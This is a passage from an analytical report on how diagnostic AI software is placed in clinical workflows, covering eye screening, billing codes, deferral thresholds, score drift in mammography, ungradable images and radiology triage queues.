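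The recipient also affects whether diseases outside the test's scope are noticed. IDx-DR does not screen for glaucoma. The Wisconsin experts noted an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, in 11 participants, 6 of whom had negative results from the software. A specialist reading the photographs for retinopathy might have noticed and mentioned the enlarged cup, but a family doctor who received a negative result would have had no reason to. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of the six had some form of glaucoma, though they stress that the numbers are too small to support a conclusion.

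Letting a specialist overrule the software is an advantage only if the specialist is right often enough when the two disagree. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined patients' eyes directly found only 33%, 34% and 73% of the disease that the same expert standard would have identified. Those doctors were not rereading photographs that software had already analysed, so the figures don't apply directly, but they suggest that sending every result to a specialist could replace some of the software's correct results with wrong ones.

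The software's accuracy can stay the same when the recipient of its report changes. Anthem's *Retinal Telescreening Systems* (2025), a coverage policy from an American insurer, describes a trial of EyeArt, a competing product, in primary care practices, general eye clinics and retina clinics. Sensitivity and specificity were similar in primary care and eye care. A patient with the disease is therefore about as likely to get a false negative in either setting, but a retina clinic has a specialist on site who could recognise the error.

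### Three billing codes for similar photographs

American insurers already pay differently for retinal photographs depending on who or what interprets them. Doctors bill using codes from Current Procedural Terminology, a list maintained by the American Medical Association. The descriptions of the three codes below all begin with the same words about imaging the retina to detect or monitor disease, so only their endings are shown. The endings come from Anthem's policy, and the payments are the 2026 national Medicare rates in Corcoran Consulting Group's *Ophthalmic Imaging CPT Codes and Payment Data* (2026).

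| Code | How the description ends | Who or what interprets the photographs | Medicare rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92227 | "with remote clinical staff review and report" | Trained staff elsewhere | $18.70 |
| 92228 | "with remote physician or other qualified health care professional interpretation and report" | A physician or similar professional elsewhere | $30.39 |
| 92229 | "point-of-care autonomous analysis and report" | Software, where the patient is | $46.76 |

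This wording dates from January 2021, and Eyefinity's *CPT Code Description Modifications Effective January 1, 2026* lists no change to any of the three codes. Before 2021 there was no code for software, and the other two differed mainly by purpose. According to Eyefinity's *CPT Code Description Modifications Effective January 1, 2021*, 92227 was for detecting retinal disease and 92228 was for monitoring and managing active disease. The 2021 revision instead distinguished the codes by who or what does the interpretation. Coders evidently still find this difficult, since the association's newsletter, CPT Assistant, published *Coding Clarification* (2026) in May to deal with continuing questions, some of which it attributed to AI.

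The codes illustrate that a recipient's inability to check a result matters most when nobody earlier in the workflow has checked it either. The American Academy of Ophthalmology (2022) gives 92228 as the correct code for remote interpretation in a programme where primary care staff take the photographs, an ophthalmology department interprets them, and the primary care doctor receives a report with recommendations. That doctor is no better able to check the report than one who receives a result from IDx-DR, but the report is based on an ophthalmologist's reading of the photographs.

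The payment rules also describe what the primary care doctor still does. AAPC's *Decode Ophthalmoscopy Reporting Confusion*, advice from an organisation for medical coders, explains that a practice can bill for a consultation in addition to 92229. The consultation covers work such as discussing the result and the possible need to see an eye specialist, but not interpreting the photographs, since the software has done that.

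Corcoran's sheet indicates that a practice generally cannot bill Medicare for both a physician's reading (92228) and the software's (92229) for the same patient on the same day. A practice that wanted an ophthalmologist to check the software's positive results before referring anyone would therefore usually receive no second payment. The rates favour using the software alone, at least before deducting its cost, because its reading earns $16 more than the physician's. CRSToday's *AI Beyond the Clinic* credits 92229 with helping to spread autonomous screening to primary care clinics, community health centres and pharmacies. A pharmacist is probably even less likely than a family doctor to question a retinal result.

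### Human graders after the software

Countries with national screening programmes have other options, because they already employ people to grade photographs. *Artificial intelligence for teleophthalmology-based diabetic retinopathy screening in a national programme* (Xie, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) modelled the cost of three arrangements, using data from 39,006 patients in Singapore's programme.

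| Arrangement | Whose photographs a person reads | Cost per patient per year |
|---|---|---|
| Human grading | Everyone's | US$77 |
| Software alone | Nobody's | US$66 |
| Software, then human grading of positives | Those the software flags | US$62 |

The mixed arrangement was about 20% cheaper than human grading, a saving of roughly $489,000 a year for Singapore's health system. Most of the saving comes from reduced grading time. Muoio, in *AI-augmented diabetic retinopathy screening programs cheaper than human grading*, reports that a person takes about two minutes to grade a case, and the software removes most of that time.

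Graders cost money, so if adding them to the software makes screening cheaper, the saving has to come later in the workflow. Their check on flagged patients mainly changes how many go on to a specialist. Suppose, as an invented example, that 50 of 1,000 patients need referral and the software has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. It flags 45 of the 50, along with 95 people who don't need to see a specialist. With software alone, all 140 get specialist appointments. If graders first spend two minutes on each of the 140, they need 4 hours and 40 minutes. If they correctly dismiss 80 of the 95 false alarms, that is three and a half minutes of grading per avoided appointment. Grading all 1,000 patients would have taken more than 33 hours.

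The general condition is simple. If grading one patient costs *g* and a specialist appointment costs *c*, checking the positives saves money when

80 × *c* > 140 × *g*,

or when an appointment costs more than 1.75 times as much as a grading. That is almost certainly true where specialists are expensive and graders are available. It could fail in a place with no trained graders, where the programme would have to set up a grading centre for a fairly small number of patients. Muoio's report also says that the mixed arrangement saves most in large programmes.

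Graders see only the cases the software flags, so they can reduce false alarms but can't recover the five patients in the example whom it missed. They may also wrongly dismiss a few of the 45 flagged patients who do need referral. The mixed arrangement therefore can't find more disease than the same software would alone at the same threshold. Xie and colleagues used cost-minimisation, which compares costs on the assumption that the alternatives work about equally well. Their $4 difference measures only cost, and a programme that gave more weight to missed disease could reasonably spend the saving on a lower threshold.

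Xie and colleagues conclude that there is a strong economic case for the software as an "assistive tool". The arrangement may well be a sensible way to run a programme, but the label is misleading because, in this report's terms, the software is assistive only for the patients it flags. In the example, 860 of the 1,000 patients would have their cases closed without a human reading them, including the five with missed disease.

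Scotland's national programme has worked on a similar principle since the early 2010s. Software grades the photographs first. Those of adequate quality with no sign of disease don't need a human grader, and graders handle the rest. Patients still get their results from a screening service with its own graders and referral routes. Software used this way can be set much more cautiously than software that sends patients directly to hospital.

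Anthem's policy describes an older evaluation of EyeArt that shows how much this matters. Tufail and colleagues ran the software on photographs from 20,258 people in 2017, and it caught 93.8% of referable retinopathy but had a specificity of just 20%. If every flag led to a specialist appointment, about 80 of every 100 healthy people would get one, and the eye clinics would be overwhelmed. If every flag led to a human grader, the programme would still avoid grading about 20 of every 100 healthy people. The same output is useless in one workflow and modestly useful in the other. (EyeArt's specificity in the later American trial was 85%, although that trial tested for more advanced disease.)

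The same policy reports a Dutch study of IDx-DR in this role, in which van der Heijden and colleagues compared the software with retinal specialists on 898 people in a diabetes care system. They expected it to greatly reduce the number of photographs that people had to grade. Its sensitivity was 68% or 91%, depending on which of two grading scales the specialists used to define disease that needed referral. On the second scale, only 12% of its positive results were correct. A grader who checked those results would have spared about seven of every eight flagged patients a trip to the specialist, but an American practice that follows the referral message has no such grader.

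### Drafted radiology reports

Newer software writes whole radiology reports. In June 2026 the Israeli company Aidoc announced that the FDA had granted a Breakthrough Device Designation to First Read, which drafts report text from chest X-rays (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). Harrison.ai announced the same designation for its drafting software in November (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). The designation gives a company closer contact with the FDA and priority in its review, but does not allow it to sell the product. According to Harrison.ai's announcement, its software is for investigational use only, and only 16% of devices with the designation have been authorised.

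Harrison.ai says that a radiologist will review, edit and approve every report. It also claims that drafts cut reporting time by 49% in a pilot study. If that figure holds up, the benefit depends on how radiologists saved the time. Less typing would be a pure gain, but less time looking at the X-ray could make the review nominal, as it might in breast screening. A draft may be harder to question than a "normal" tag, because the radiologist starts from finished sentences and has to notice what they leave out.

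Now suppose the hospital sent the draft straight to the doctor who ordered the X-ray. The software would be the same, but its use would be autonomous. That doctor might still catch some mistakes. Harrison.ai's drafts draw on the patient's history and earlier reports, and a doctor who knows the patient could spot a reference to an operation that never took place. But she couldn't tell that the draft had left out a small shadow behind the heart. She might not even know there was anything to check, because a draft that no radiologist has read can look the same as a signed report.

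IDx-DR was easier to prepare for a recipient who can't read the image. It has two possible results for one disease, each with a measured error rate and a fixed next step. A drafted X-ray report can describe the size and position of dozens of findings, compare them with an earlier image and suggest further tests. Any of these can be wrong, and no single sensitivity figure covers them all. To make a draft safe for the same kind of recipient, a company would need to measure the errors that matter for each important finding and decide what the doctor should do when the wording is uncertain.

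The published claims help little with that. Harrison.ai reports that in its internal tests, covering 14 findings, the drafts contained on average 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed. This is encouraging for a radiologist who works with the drafts, but a referring doctor needs to know how many abnormalities the drafts missed that the radiologist would have found, and how many they reported that weren't there. The 63% figure doesn't measure either. *Autonomous vs. Assistive AI*, a marketing article from Digital Diagnostics, the company that now makes IDx-DR, claims that autonomous products need far more stringent testing because there is no human safety net. The point is sound, though the company has an obvious interest in making it.

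The change could also happen without anyone deciding on it. Emergency doctors often can't wait for a signed report, and Imaging Technology News cites research showing that the time to interpret outpatient scans more than doubled between 2014 and 2023. If a hospital's record system displayed drafts before a radiologist had signed them, a doctor might discharge a patient based on a draft. The radiologist would still sign every report, perhaps three hours later, and the hospital could truthfully call the software assistive, even though the doctor had already used the draft as the result.

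## What happens to uncertain and unreadable results

When the software has no clear finding, the workflow needs a rule for who decides the case. That rule affects how many cases the workflow closes without a human reading them and how many patients with disease it fails to diagnose.

### Two thresholds instead of one

The man with the cough had a score of 0.12, so with a single threshold of 0.20 the software returned "normal". It would have returned the same result for a score of 0.01, even though "normal" is a much safer conclusion at that score. Two thresholds can separate these cases. If the clinic sets them at 0.10 and 0.60, scores below 0.10 count as confident normal, scores above 0.60 as confident abnormal, and scores in between as uncertain. The man's X-ray is now uncertain, so a radiologist reads it.

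Suppose the clinic closes the confident normal cases unread and has clinicians read the rest. Let *t* be the lower threshold and *p* the prevalence. Let *D*(*t*) be the share of diseased patients who score below *t*, and *H*(*t*) the share of healthy patients who do. Then, as shares of everyone tested:

closed unread = *p* × *D*(*t*) + (1 − *p*) × *H*(*t*)

missed = *p* × *D*(*t*)

Raising the threshold *t* can only increase the numbers of healthy and diseased patients whose cases are closed. Where disease is rare, nearly all the closed cases come from the healthy group, so a good threshold has many healthy patients below it and very few diseased ones. How well the software separates the two groups limits what any threshold can achieve, but people choose which threshold the clinic uses.

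The upper threshold affects neither quantity as long as a clinician reads the cases the software confidently calls abnormal. If the workflow refers those patients automatically, the software alone decides their cases too, and its errors there are false alarms rather than misses.

### Decision referral in breast screening

*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) tested a two-threshold design called decision referral. PRAIM, which also used Vara's software, followed the same design. The software tags mammograms below the lower threshold "normal", and the safety net covers those above the upper one. The radiologist reads all untagged mammograms without first seeing any output from the software.

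The researchers set the lower threshold so that a chosen share of cancers in a separate set of mammograms scored above it, and the upper threshold so that a chosen share of healthy women scored below it. In their main setting, these shares were 97% and 98%. They then simulated the workflow on 82,851 mammograms from two German sites that had supplied no training data, weighting the results to match a real screening population. The table shows the effect of changing the lower threshold while keeping the upper one at 98%.

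| Share of cancers meant to score above the lower threshold | Mammograms tagged normal | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 44.5% | 91.0% | 93.3% |
| 98% | 53.1% | 90.7% | 93.7% |
| 97% | 63.0% | 89.8% | 94.3% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 88.3% | 95.2% |
| One radiologist, no software | None | 87.2% | 93.4% |

At the main setting, the combination had higher sensitivity and specificity than a single radiologist. The software alone did worse than the radiologist on both, with a sensitivity of 84.6% and a specificity of 91.3%. The combination did better because the software was more accurate than the radiologists on the mammograms it scored confidently, and the radiologists decided the others.

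The formulas give a sense of the price. Take 100,000 women, 600 of whom have a cancer that double reading would find. At the 99% setting, the workflow closes about 44,500 mammograms unread, including 6 with cancer. At 97%, it closes 63,000, including 18. The extra 18,500 closed cases cost 12 cancers, or one in about 1,500. Moving on to 95% closes another 10,800 and costs 12 more, or one in 900. Each further step saves less reading per cancer lost. (These are rough figures, because the cancer shares are targets set on one group of mammograms and the closed shares come from another.)

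Raising the upper threshold reduces false alarms but also lowers sensitivity. With the lower threshold held at 97%, a stricter safety net set at 99% cut sensitivity from 89.8% to 88.4% and raised specificity from 94.3% to 95.0%. The number of mammograms tagged normal did not change.

The simulation's results are probably too favorable, for two reasons. First, it assumed that the radiologist would accept every "normal" tag and every warning. Leibig and colleagues argue that radiologists who correct wrong outputs could only improve the results, but radiologists can also overrule correct ones. Second, as with PRAIM's tagged cases, the count excludes cancers that both radiologists overlooked, for which *D*(*t*) could be considerably higher. Vara funded the study and employed several of its authors.

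### Deferring to whoever is more likely to be right

Handing an uncertain case to a clinician helps only if the clinician is better than the software at that kind of case. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) presents CoDoC, a method built around this comparison. CoDoC is a small program added to an existing diagnostic product without changing it.

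To train it, a hospital needs three facts about each of a set of past cases: the diagnostic software's score, the clinician's opinion, and whether the patient turned out to have the disease. CoDoC doesn't use the images. From these records it estimates, for each score *z*, how much would be gained by deferring to the clinician. When *z* is below the operating threshold, so that the software's own answer would be "normal", the gain is:

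*A*(*z*) = λ × (share of diseased patients who score *z* and whom the clinician flags) − (1 − λ) × (share of healthy patients who score *z* and whom the clinician flags)

The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much sensitivity matters relative to specificity. Above the threshold, the formula instead counts clearing healthy patients as a gain for the clinician and clearing diseased ones as a loss. CoDoC defers to the clinician wherever *A*(*z*) is positive.

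Suppose λ is 0.5 and a band of scores just below the threshold contains 10% of diseased patients and 5% of healthy ones. Clinicians would flag 70% of the diseased patients in the band and 20% of the healthy ones, so the gain is 0.5 × 7% − 0.5 × 1%, or 3 percentage points, and the cases go to a clinician. Suppose also that a band of very low scores contains 1% of diseased patients and 60% of healthy ones, and that clinicians would flag 50% of the diseased patients in it and 4% of the healthy ones. The gain is 0.5 × 0.5% − 0.5 × 2.4%, or about −1 point. The software's "normal" stands because the false alarms would outweigh the extra cases of disease caught.

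If a hospital has only a few dozen past cancers, many different pairs of thresholds will perform equally well on its records, which makes it hard to choose between them. Dvijotham and colleagues therefore smooth the estimates across neighbouring scores before looking for the points where *A*(*z*) crosses zero. When they had plenty of data, their method gave nearly the same results as searching directly for the best thresholds, as Leibig and colleagues had done. On a smaller American dataset, their method did better on new cases.

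On records from 25,856 women in British breast screening, CoDoC with deferral to ordinary double reading found as many cancers as double reading alone. It recalled 41 women per 1,000 instead of 48, and needed 0.7 human readings per case instead of 2.1. The records included cancers found up to 39 months later, so the test was harder than one limited to cancers found at screening. CoDoC also deferred more often for women over 70, in whom the diagnostic software gave more false alarms than the readers did, although CoDoC's only input was the software's score.

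The tuberculosis results better show the limits of deferral. The researchers applied CoDoC to chest X-rays from three screening centres in Dhaka to determine which patients should have a genetic sputum test. Of the five commercial products they tried it with, deferral raised specificity for three by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points without a meaningful loss of sensitivity, but added nothing for the two most accurate. To see whether a better deferral rule could have helped, the researchers allowed up to ten separate deferral regions and trained the rule on the test cases themselves, which would normally invalidate the test. Even then the gain was negligible. For those two products, an extra radiologist reading chosen by the score would have taken time without improving accuracy.

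The division of strengths is clearer in *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, a study of liver scans that found radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the model at diagnosing early fibrosis. Its combined system needed 73.7% to 92.0% fewer assessments by radiologists. The deferral method also affects how many cases people must review. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) compared two methods for diagnosing fluid around the lungs. Both scored the same on a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, but the method that took the model's uncertainty into account deferred 36% of patients, while the other deferred 69%.

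CoDoC has not been shown to work in a clinic. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, call the research purely theoretical because it used only historical records. The clinicians in those records read every kind of case. If they read only the deferred ones, they might flag more or fewer patients than before, and the estimates behind *A*(*z*) would then no longer be accurate.

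### Delegating by more than a score

A score also leaves out most of what a clinician knows about the patient. Jia and colleagues criticise both decision referral and CoDoC for this, and add that some decisions are important enough to need a person even when the software's confidence score is high. Under their proposal for delegated autonomy, each case is handled by the software alone, a clinician alone, or a clinician with the software's output. The choice depends on the type of task, the patient's history, the seriousness of a possible error, the confidence score, and the known weaknesses of both the software and the clinicians.

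They work this out for COBIx, a program that analyses microscope slides of bowel biopsies. These make up about a tenth of tissue samples sent to laboratories, and 30–40% of them are normal. The proposed steps are as follows:

1. A quality check sends blurred or folded slides, and slides with too little bowel tissue, to a pathologist.
2. Patients with a condition that COBIx cannot recognise also go to a pathologist. One example is graft-versus-host disease, which the clinic can suspect from a history of transplantation.
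3. COBIx classifies the remaining slides as normal or as one of four kinds of abnormal, with a confidence score.
4. A pathologist reviews every confident abnormal slide with the output in view. Uncertain slides also go to a pathologist, who can ask to see the output.
5. A confident normal slide becomes a final report without review only if the doctor who took the biopsy also saw nothing abnormal through the endoscope.

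The last step checks COBIx's result against the endoscopy, which the clinic already has. Suppose COBIx classifies 2% of diseased biopsies as normal with high confidence, and the endoscopy looked normal in a tenth of those cases. Only 0.2% of diseased patients would then have their cases closed unread. The benefit shrinks if the two checks tend to fail on the same patients. Microscopic colitis, for instance, usually leaves the bowel looking normal through an endoscope, so the endoscopy offers little protection if COBIx misses it.

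Jia and colleagues report no results for this workflow, so its error rate and its effect on pathologists' time are unknown. They warn that the saving may be smaller than the share of closed cases suggests, because normal slides are the quickest to read. Pathologists in training also learn from simple cases, and could lose their sense of what is normal if they rarely see any. (The proposal also states that no device has approval for autonomous use, which overlooks IDx-DR.)

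### When the scores shift

Every threshold discussed so far depends on scores keeping the meaning they had when someone chose the threshold. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) found that this meaning can change quickly. The study examined Google's mammography system in the NHS, the British public health service, as a possible replacement for the second reader.

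The first part of the study looked back at 115,973 women screened at five services, mostly in 2015 and 2016, and followed them for 39 months. The software had a sensitivity of 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first reader, and a specificity of 94.3%, compared with 95.2%. Both sensitivities are low because the count also included cancers diagnosed between screening rounds or at the next round. In a simulation, replacing the second reader with the software raised cancer detection by 17.7% and cut total reading time by about a third, even though arbitration readings rose by 60%.

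The researchers then connected the software to two London services between November 2023 and February 2024. It processed 9,266 cases, but the results did not affect the women's care. The initial thresholds came from the historical data. After about two weeks, the researchers compared the share of women the software would have recalled with the share flagged by the first human reader, then adjusted the thresholds.

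| | Software, initial threshold | First reader, same period | Software, adjusted threshold | First reader, same period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The software still distinguished cancers from healthy breasts as well as before. The area under the curve, which measures how well scores rank diseased cases above healthy ones, was 0.98 in both the old and the new data. But the scores had shifted relative to the threshold *t*, so the same threshold produced many more flags, which means *H*(*t*) had fallen.

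One likely cause was new equipment. In the historical data, the software recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer mammography machine and 6.3% of those imaged on an older model by the same manufacturer. Kelly and colleagues also point to changes in the mix of cases and in the readers, whose specificity had risen over the years.

The adjustment only partly worked. The team wanted the software's recall rate to be no more than 2 percentage points above the first reader's. Service 1 ended at that limit, while Service 2 was still 5.3 points above. Recall rates also varied widely from week to week, which makes it hard to tell a lasting shift from an unusual fortnight.

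This shift was relatively easy to notice because it produced false alarms. A shift in the other direction would lower the scores of women with and without cancer. A programme that closed low-scoring cases unread would then close more of them, and the fall in its recall rate might look like an improvement. The missed cancers would take months or years to appear. Such a programme therefore needs to investigate unexpected falls in its recall rate as seriously as rises, and to have radiologists read a random sample of the closed cases after any change of equipment.

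### Photographs that the software cannot read

The software in the NHS study also could not process some mammograms, such as those with breast implants or incomplete sets of images. Kelly and colleagues kept those cases in ordinary double reading, so replacing the second reader cut the number of initial human readings by 46.4% instead of 50%. Their counts imply that about 9,000 of 125,000 women would still have needed a second human reader.

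A general practice that screens for diabetic eye disease often has no such readers, so an ungradable result can lead to a referral or to no follow-up.

Consider a hypothetical clinic that screens 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have retinopathy that needs treatment. The software finds 100 photographs ungradable, and 20 of these belong to patients with the disease. That is twice the rate in the clinic as a whole, which is plausible because cataracts blur photographs and are more common in people who have had diabetes for a long time. The other 900 patients include 80 with the disease and 820 without it. With sensitivity and specificity both at 90%, the software gives these results:

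- It correctly flags 72 diseased patients and misses 8.
- It correctly clears 738 healthy patients and falsely flags 82.

That makes 154 positive results and 746 negative ones. What happens to the other 100 patients depends on the clinic.

| Rule for ungradable photographs | Patients referred | Diseased patients who reach care | Diseased patients lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refer to a specialist | 254 | 92 | 8 |
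| No follow-up | 154 | 72 | 28 |

The clinic's rule for ungradable photographs matters more here than any possible improvement to the software's findings. Software that made no errors on readable photographs would get 80 diseased patients to care if the clinic ignored the ungradable ones. The imperfect software gets 92 to care if the clinic refers every patient with an ungradable photograph, assuming they all attend.

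How a clinic handles ungradable photographs also changes which sensitivity figure is accurate. The manufacturer can correctly report 90% for readable photographs. Among everyone who came to be screened, sensitivity is 92% in the clinic that refers patients with ungradable photographs and 72% in the one that doesn't. A buyer who sees only the 90% figure cannot work out the other two without knowing how many photographs were ungradable and how many of those patients had the disease.

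Referring everyone also causes problems, as Google learned in an early field study in Thailand. Over eight months, researchers visited 11 clinics where nurses photographed patients' retinas and used a deep-learning system to check for diabetic eye disease. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes a conflict between the system's image-quality thresholds and the photographs that clinics with limited resources could produce. Lighting differed from clinic to clinic, and some photographs were blurred or had dark areas.

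Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explains that the system might reject flawed photographs as a precaution, because the flaws could hide something important. A clinician used to similar pictures might have been able to read them. Under the original study protocol, every patient with an ungradable photograph was automatically referred to an ophthalmologist, which could mean a long journey and a day off work for someone with healthy eyes. The researchers changed the protocol so that eye specialists first reviewed the ungradable photographs alongside the patients' records and decided whether a referral was necessary. After this change, the same photograph and output no longer always led to a referral.

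The study is several years old, and newer systems may handle poor photographs better. Referrals were still common in a Thai study that ran until March 2020. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports that 2,412 of 7,651 patients (31.5%) needed a referral because of eye disease, poor vision or an ungradable image. Retina specialists also reviewed every image as a safety measure, so a patient the software missed still had a good chance of being found.

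The hypothetical clinic could adopt a cheaper version of that check by hiring a human grader to read only the positive and ungradable photographs, 254 instead of 1,000. Suppose the grader can read 60 of the 100 ungradable photographs, and 10 of those 60 show disease. If the grader makes no mistakes, the clinic refers those 10 patients and the 40 whose photographs the grader can't read. It avoids 50 unnecessary specialist visits, and all 20 diseased patients in the ungradable group still reach care.

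As in the mixed arrangement modelled for Singapore, the software would be used assistively for the 154 patients with positive results and autonomously for the 746 with negative results, including the eight cases it missed.

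## Triage that reorders cases and triage that closes them

In an emergency department, triage means sorting patients by urgency, with the expectation that a doctor will eventually see them all. Companies and health services also apply the word to two different uses of diagnostic software. Prioritisation changes the order in which clinicians read cases but removes none. Rule-out removes cases that the software classifies as normal from the reading list. The eye clinic that had a grader read 254 of 1,000 photographs used rule-out for the other 746.

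Prioritisation and rule-out each need only a score and a threshold, so one program can do both. If the software misses a sick patient, a clinician still reads the case under prioritisation, though late, but no clinician reads it under rule-out.

### A queue with one radiologist

Suppose one radiologist works through a list alone. Cases arrive at random, one every 12.5 minutes on average. Reading times average 10 minutes and follow an exponential distribution, which means many short readings and a few very long ones. The radiologist is therefore busy 80% of the time. That may sound comfortable, but cases bunch together, and the average case waits 40 minutes before the radiologist opens it:

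average wait = *s* × *b* ÷ (1 − *b*) = 10 × 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 40 minutes

Here *s* is the average reading time and *b* is the share of time the radiologist is busy.

Now let software flag a share *f* of the cases. The radiologist finishes whatever case is open, then takes flagged cases before all others:

wait for flagged cases = *s* × *b* ÷ (1 − *f* × *b*)

wait for other cases = *s* × *b* ÷ [(1 − *f* × *b*) × (1 − *b*)]

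If *f* is 10%, flagged cases wait an average of 8.7 minutes and the others 43.5. The 8 in each numerator is the average number of minutes a new case waits for the open one to finish, so the average wait for flagged cases can't fall below that.

If the software instead closes a share *c* of cases unread, the radiologist is busy for only (1 − *c*) × *b* of the time, and this lower figure replaces *b* in the first formula. Closing 40% of cases reduces the radiologist's busy time to 48%, and the wait falls to 10 × 0.48 ÷ 0.52, or 9.2 minutes.

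| Arrangement | Cases the radiologist reads | Average wait | An urgent case that the software misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No software | All | 40 minutes | Waits 40 minutes |
| Software moves 10% to the front | All | 8.7 minutes for those, 43.5 for the rest | Waits 43.5 minutes |
| Software closes 40% | 60% | 9.2 minutes | Stays unread |

Prioritisation does not reduce the amount of reading. The average wait across all patients is still 40 minutes, because flagged patients wait less but every other patient waits 3.5 minutes longer. Rule-out removes two-fifths of the reading and cuts the wait by three-quarters for everyone still on the list. A department short of radiologists therefore has much more to gain from rule-out than from prioritisation.

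A fairer comparison applies both kinds of triage to the same 40% of cases. If the radiologist reads them last, they wait 77 minutes and the other 60% wait 15.4. Closing them unread would save each of the other patients about six more minutes, but a sick patient among the 40% would have their diagnosis missed rather than delayed by 37 minutes.

These numbers depend on the assumptions. If the closed cases are quick to read, as normal ones usually are, closing them frees less time. If they average 5 minutes and the rest 13.3, so that the overall average is still 10, closing them cuts the wait by about half, from 46.7 minutes to 23.7. The delay that prioritisation adds to unflagged cases also grows with the workload. When the radiologist is busy 95% of the time, an unflagged case waits 20 minutes longer than it would without software.

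The formulas are standard queueing theory. Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, give general versions for any number of priority classes and unequal reading times. All of them work at the FDA. (Their paper also has a shortcut for two classes under the heading of uninterrupted reading. It yields 0.9 and 44.3 minutes for this example, which are the waits when a radiologist drops the open case as soon as a flagged one arrives.)

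### How much time prioritisation saves

An earlier FDA model, described in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2023), assumed that kind of interruption. In the same clinic, with a disease prevalence of 10% and software with 95% sensitivity and 88% specificity, patients with the disease waited about 36 minutes less on average. That average includes the 5% of them whom the software missed, who waited roughly 10 minutes longer than they would have without it because false alarms roughly doubled the number of cases that could jump ahead of them.

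Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis of stroke trials in which treating patients 15 minutes sooner left 3.9% of them with less disability. If harm is proportional to delay and the whole delay carries through to treatment, a 10-minute delay would leave about 2.6% of the missed patients worse off. The benefit of saving the average patient 36 minutes outweighs that harm.

Hospital data suggest that the time saved depends on how busy the department is, as the formulas predict. Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, studied CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lungs, at one American academic hospital before and after it installed Aidoc's BriefCase. They measured the time from the end of the scan to the first report for patients who had an embolism.

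| | Before | After | Saving (95% confidence interval) | Saving the model predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours | 68.9 minutes | 46.7 minutes | 22.2 (5.9 to 38.6) | 29.6 |
| Nights, weekends and holidays | 44.8 minutes | 42.0 minutes | 2.8 (−11.1 to 16.7) | 2.1 |

The same software saved 22 minutes in a busy department and perhaps nothing in a quiet one. Cases arrived about every two minutes during working hours and every three minutes at other times. The difference is small, but waits grow steeply as a department approaches capacity.

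Other things may have changed between the study's two periods, and the researchers had to discard 5,327 of 16,579 scans because staff had entered completion times that fell after the reports. Other hospitals have reported anything from no clear time saving to a large one. Still, the model deserves some trust because it was about right for both busy and quiet hours.

### Stroke alerts

In 2018, Viz.ai's ContaCT became the first triage product that the FDA authorised. It checks CT angiograms (scans of the brain's blood vessels) for large vessel occlusion, a blockage in a main artery that doctors can often remove if they act quickly. According to the FDA, when the software detects a suspected blockage, it sends a text notification to a neurovascular specialist, who can preview the images on a phone.

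The FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for ContaCT* describes the device as a "notification-only, parallel workflow tool". "Parallel" means the radiologist reads the scan as usual whether or not the software sends an alert. ContaCT therefore affects the queue even less than the software in the example. It brings in a second clinician early but leaves the radiologist's list unchanged, so a patient it misses should wait no longer than before, unless alerts for other patients draw the radiologist away.

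The FDA's authorisation letter limits what the specialist may do with an alert. The phone images are compressed and not for diagnosis. The specialist must view the full images on a diagnostic screen, evaluate the patient and talk to the treating physician before making decisions about care. In a later filing, available at Innolitics, the company calls the product by its new name, Viz LVO, and adds that nobody should rely on it to make or confirm a diagnosis.

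The FDA reviewed a retrospective study of 300 scans that compared the software with two neuroradiologists, AuntMinnie reported. For 85 of those cases, from two sites, the company also compared the software's time to notify a specialist with the time in ordinary care, according to Innolitics. This evidence is reasonable support for an alert that comes on top of a full reading, but it would be weak support for closing the scans that set off no alert.

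But clinicians can come to treat the absence of an alert as a result, as they can an unsigned draft report. A stroke team that has learned that the software nearly always alerts them to a blockage may take the absence of an alert as a negative scan and stand down before the radiologist has read it. The FDA has since written to hospitals and clinicians about how they should use this kind of software. In its letter, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion*, the agency asks them to report adverse events promptly.

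### Several findings in one queue

Hospitals have begun to run several triage programs on the same list. Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues count more than 87 FDA-cleared triage products, most of them for a single condition. The share of flagged cases rises whether a hospital buys several programs or one that looks for many findings on a CT scan. In the one-radiologist queue, flagging 40% of cases instead of 10% raises the wait from 8.7 to 11.8 minutes for flagged cases and from 43.5 to 58.8 minutes for unflagged cases. At the 40% rate, an urgent case that the software misses waits almost 19 minutes longer than it would with no software.

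The same goes for patients with an urgent condition that none of the programs look for. The FDA researchers simulated brain scans from patients with large vessel occlusion, subdural haemorrhage (bleeding between the brain and its outer covering) or subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding closer to the brain's surface). They gave the radiologist software for the first two only. Patients with those two conditions waited less, while those with subarachnoid haemorrhage waited considerably longer, even though the researchers had ranked it as more urgent than subdural haemorrhage.

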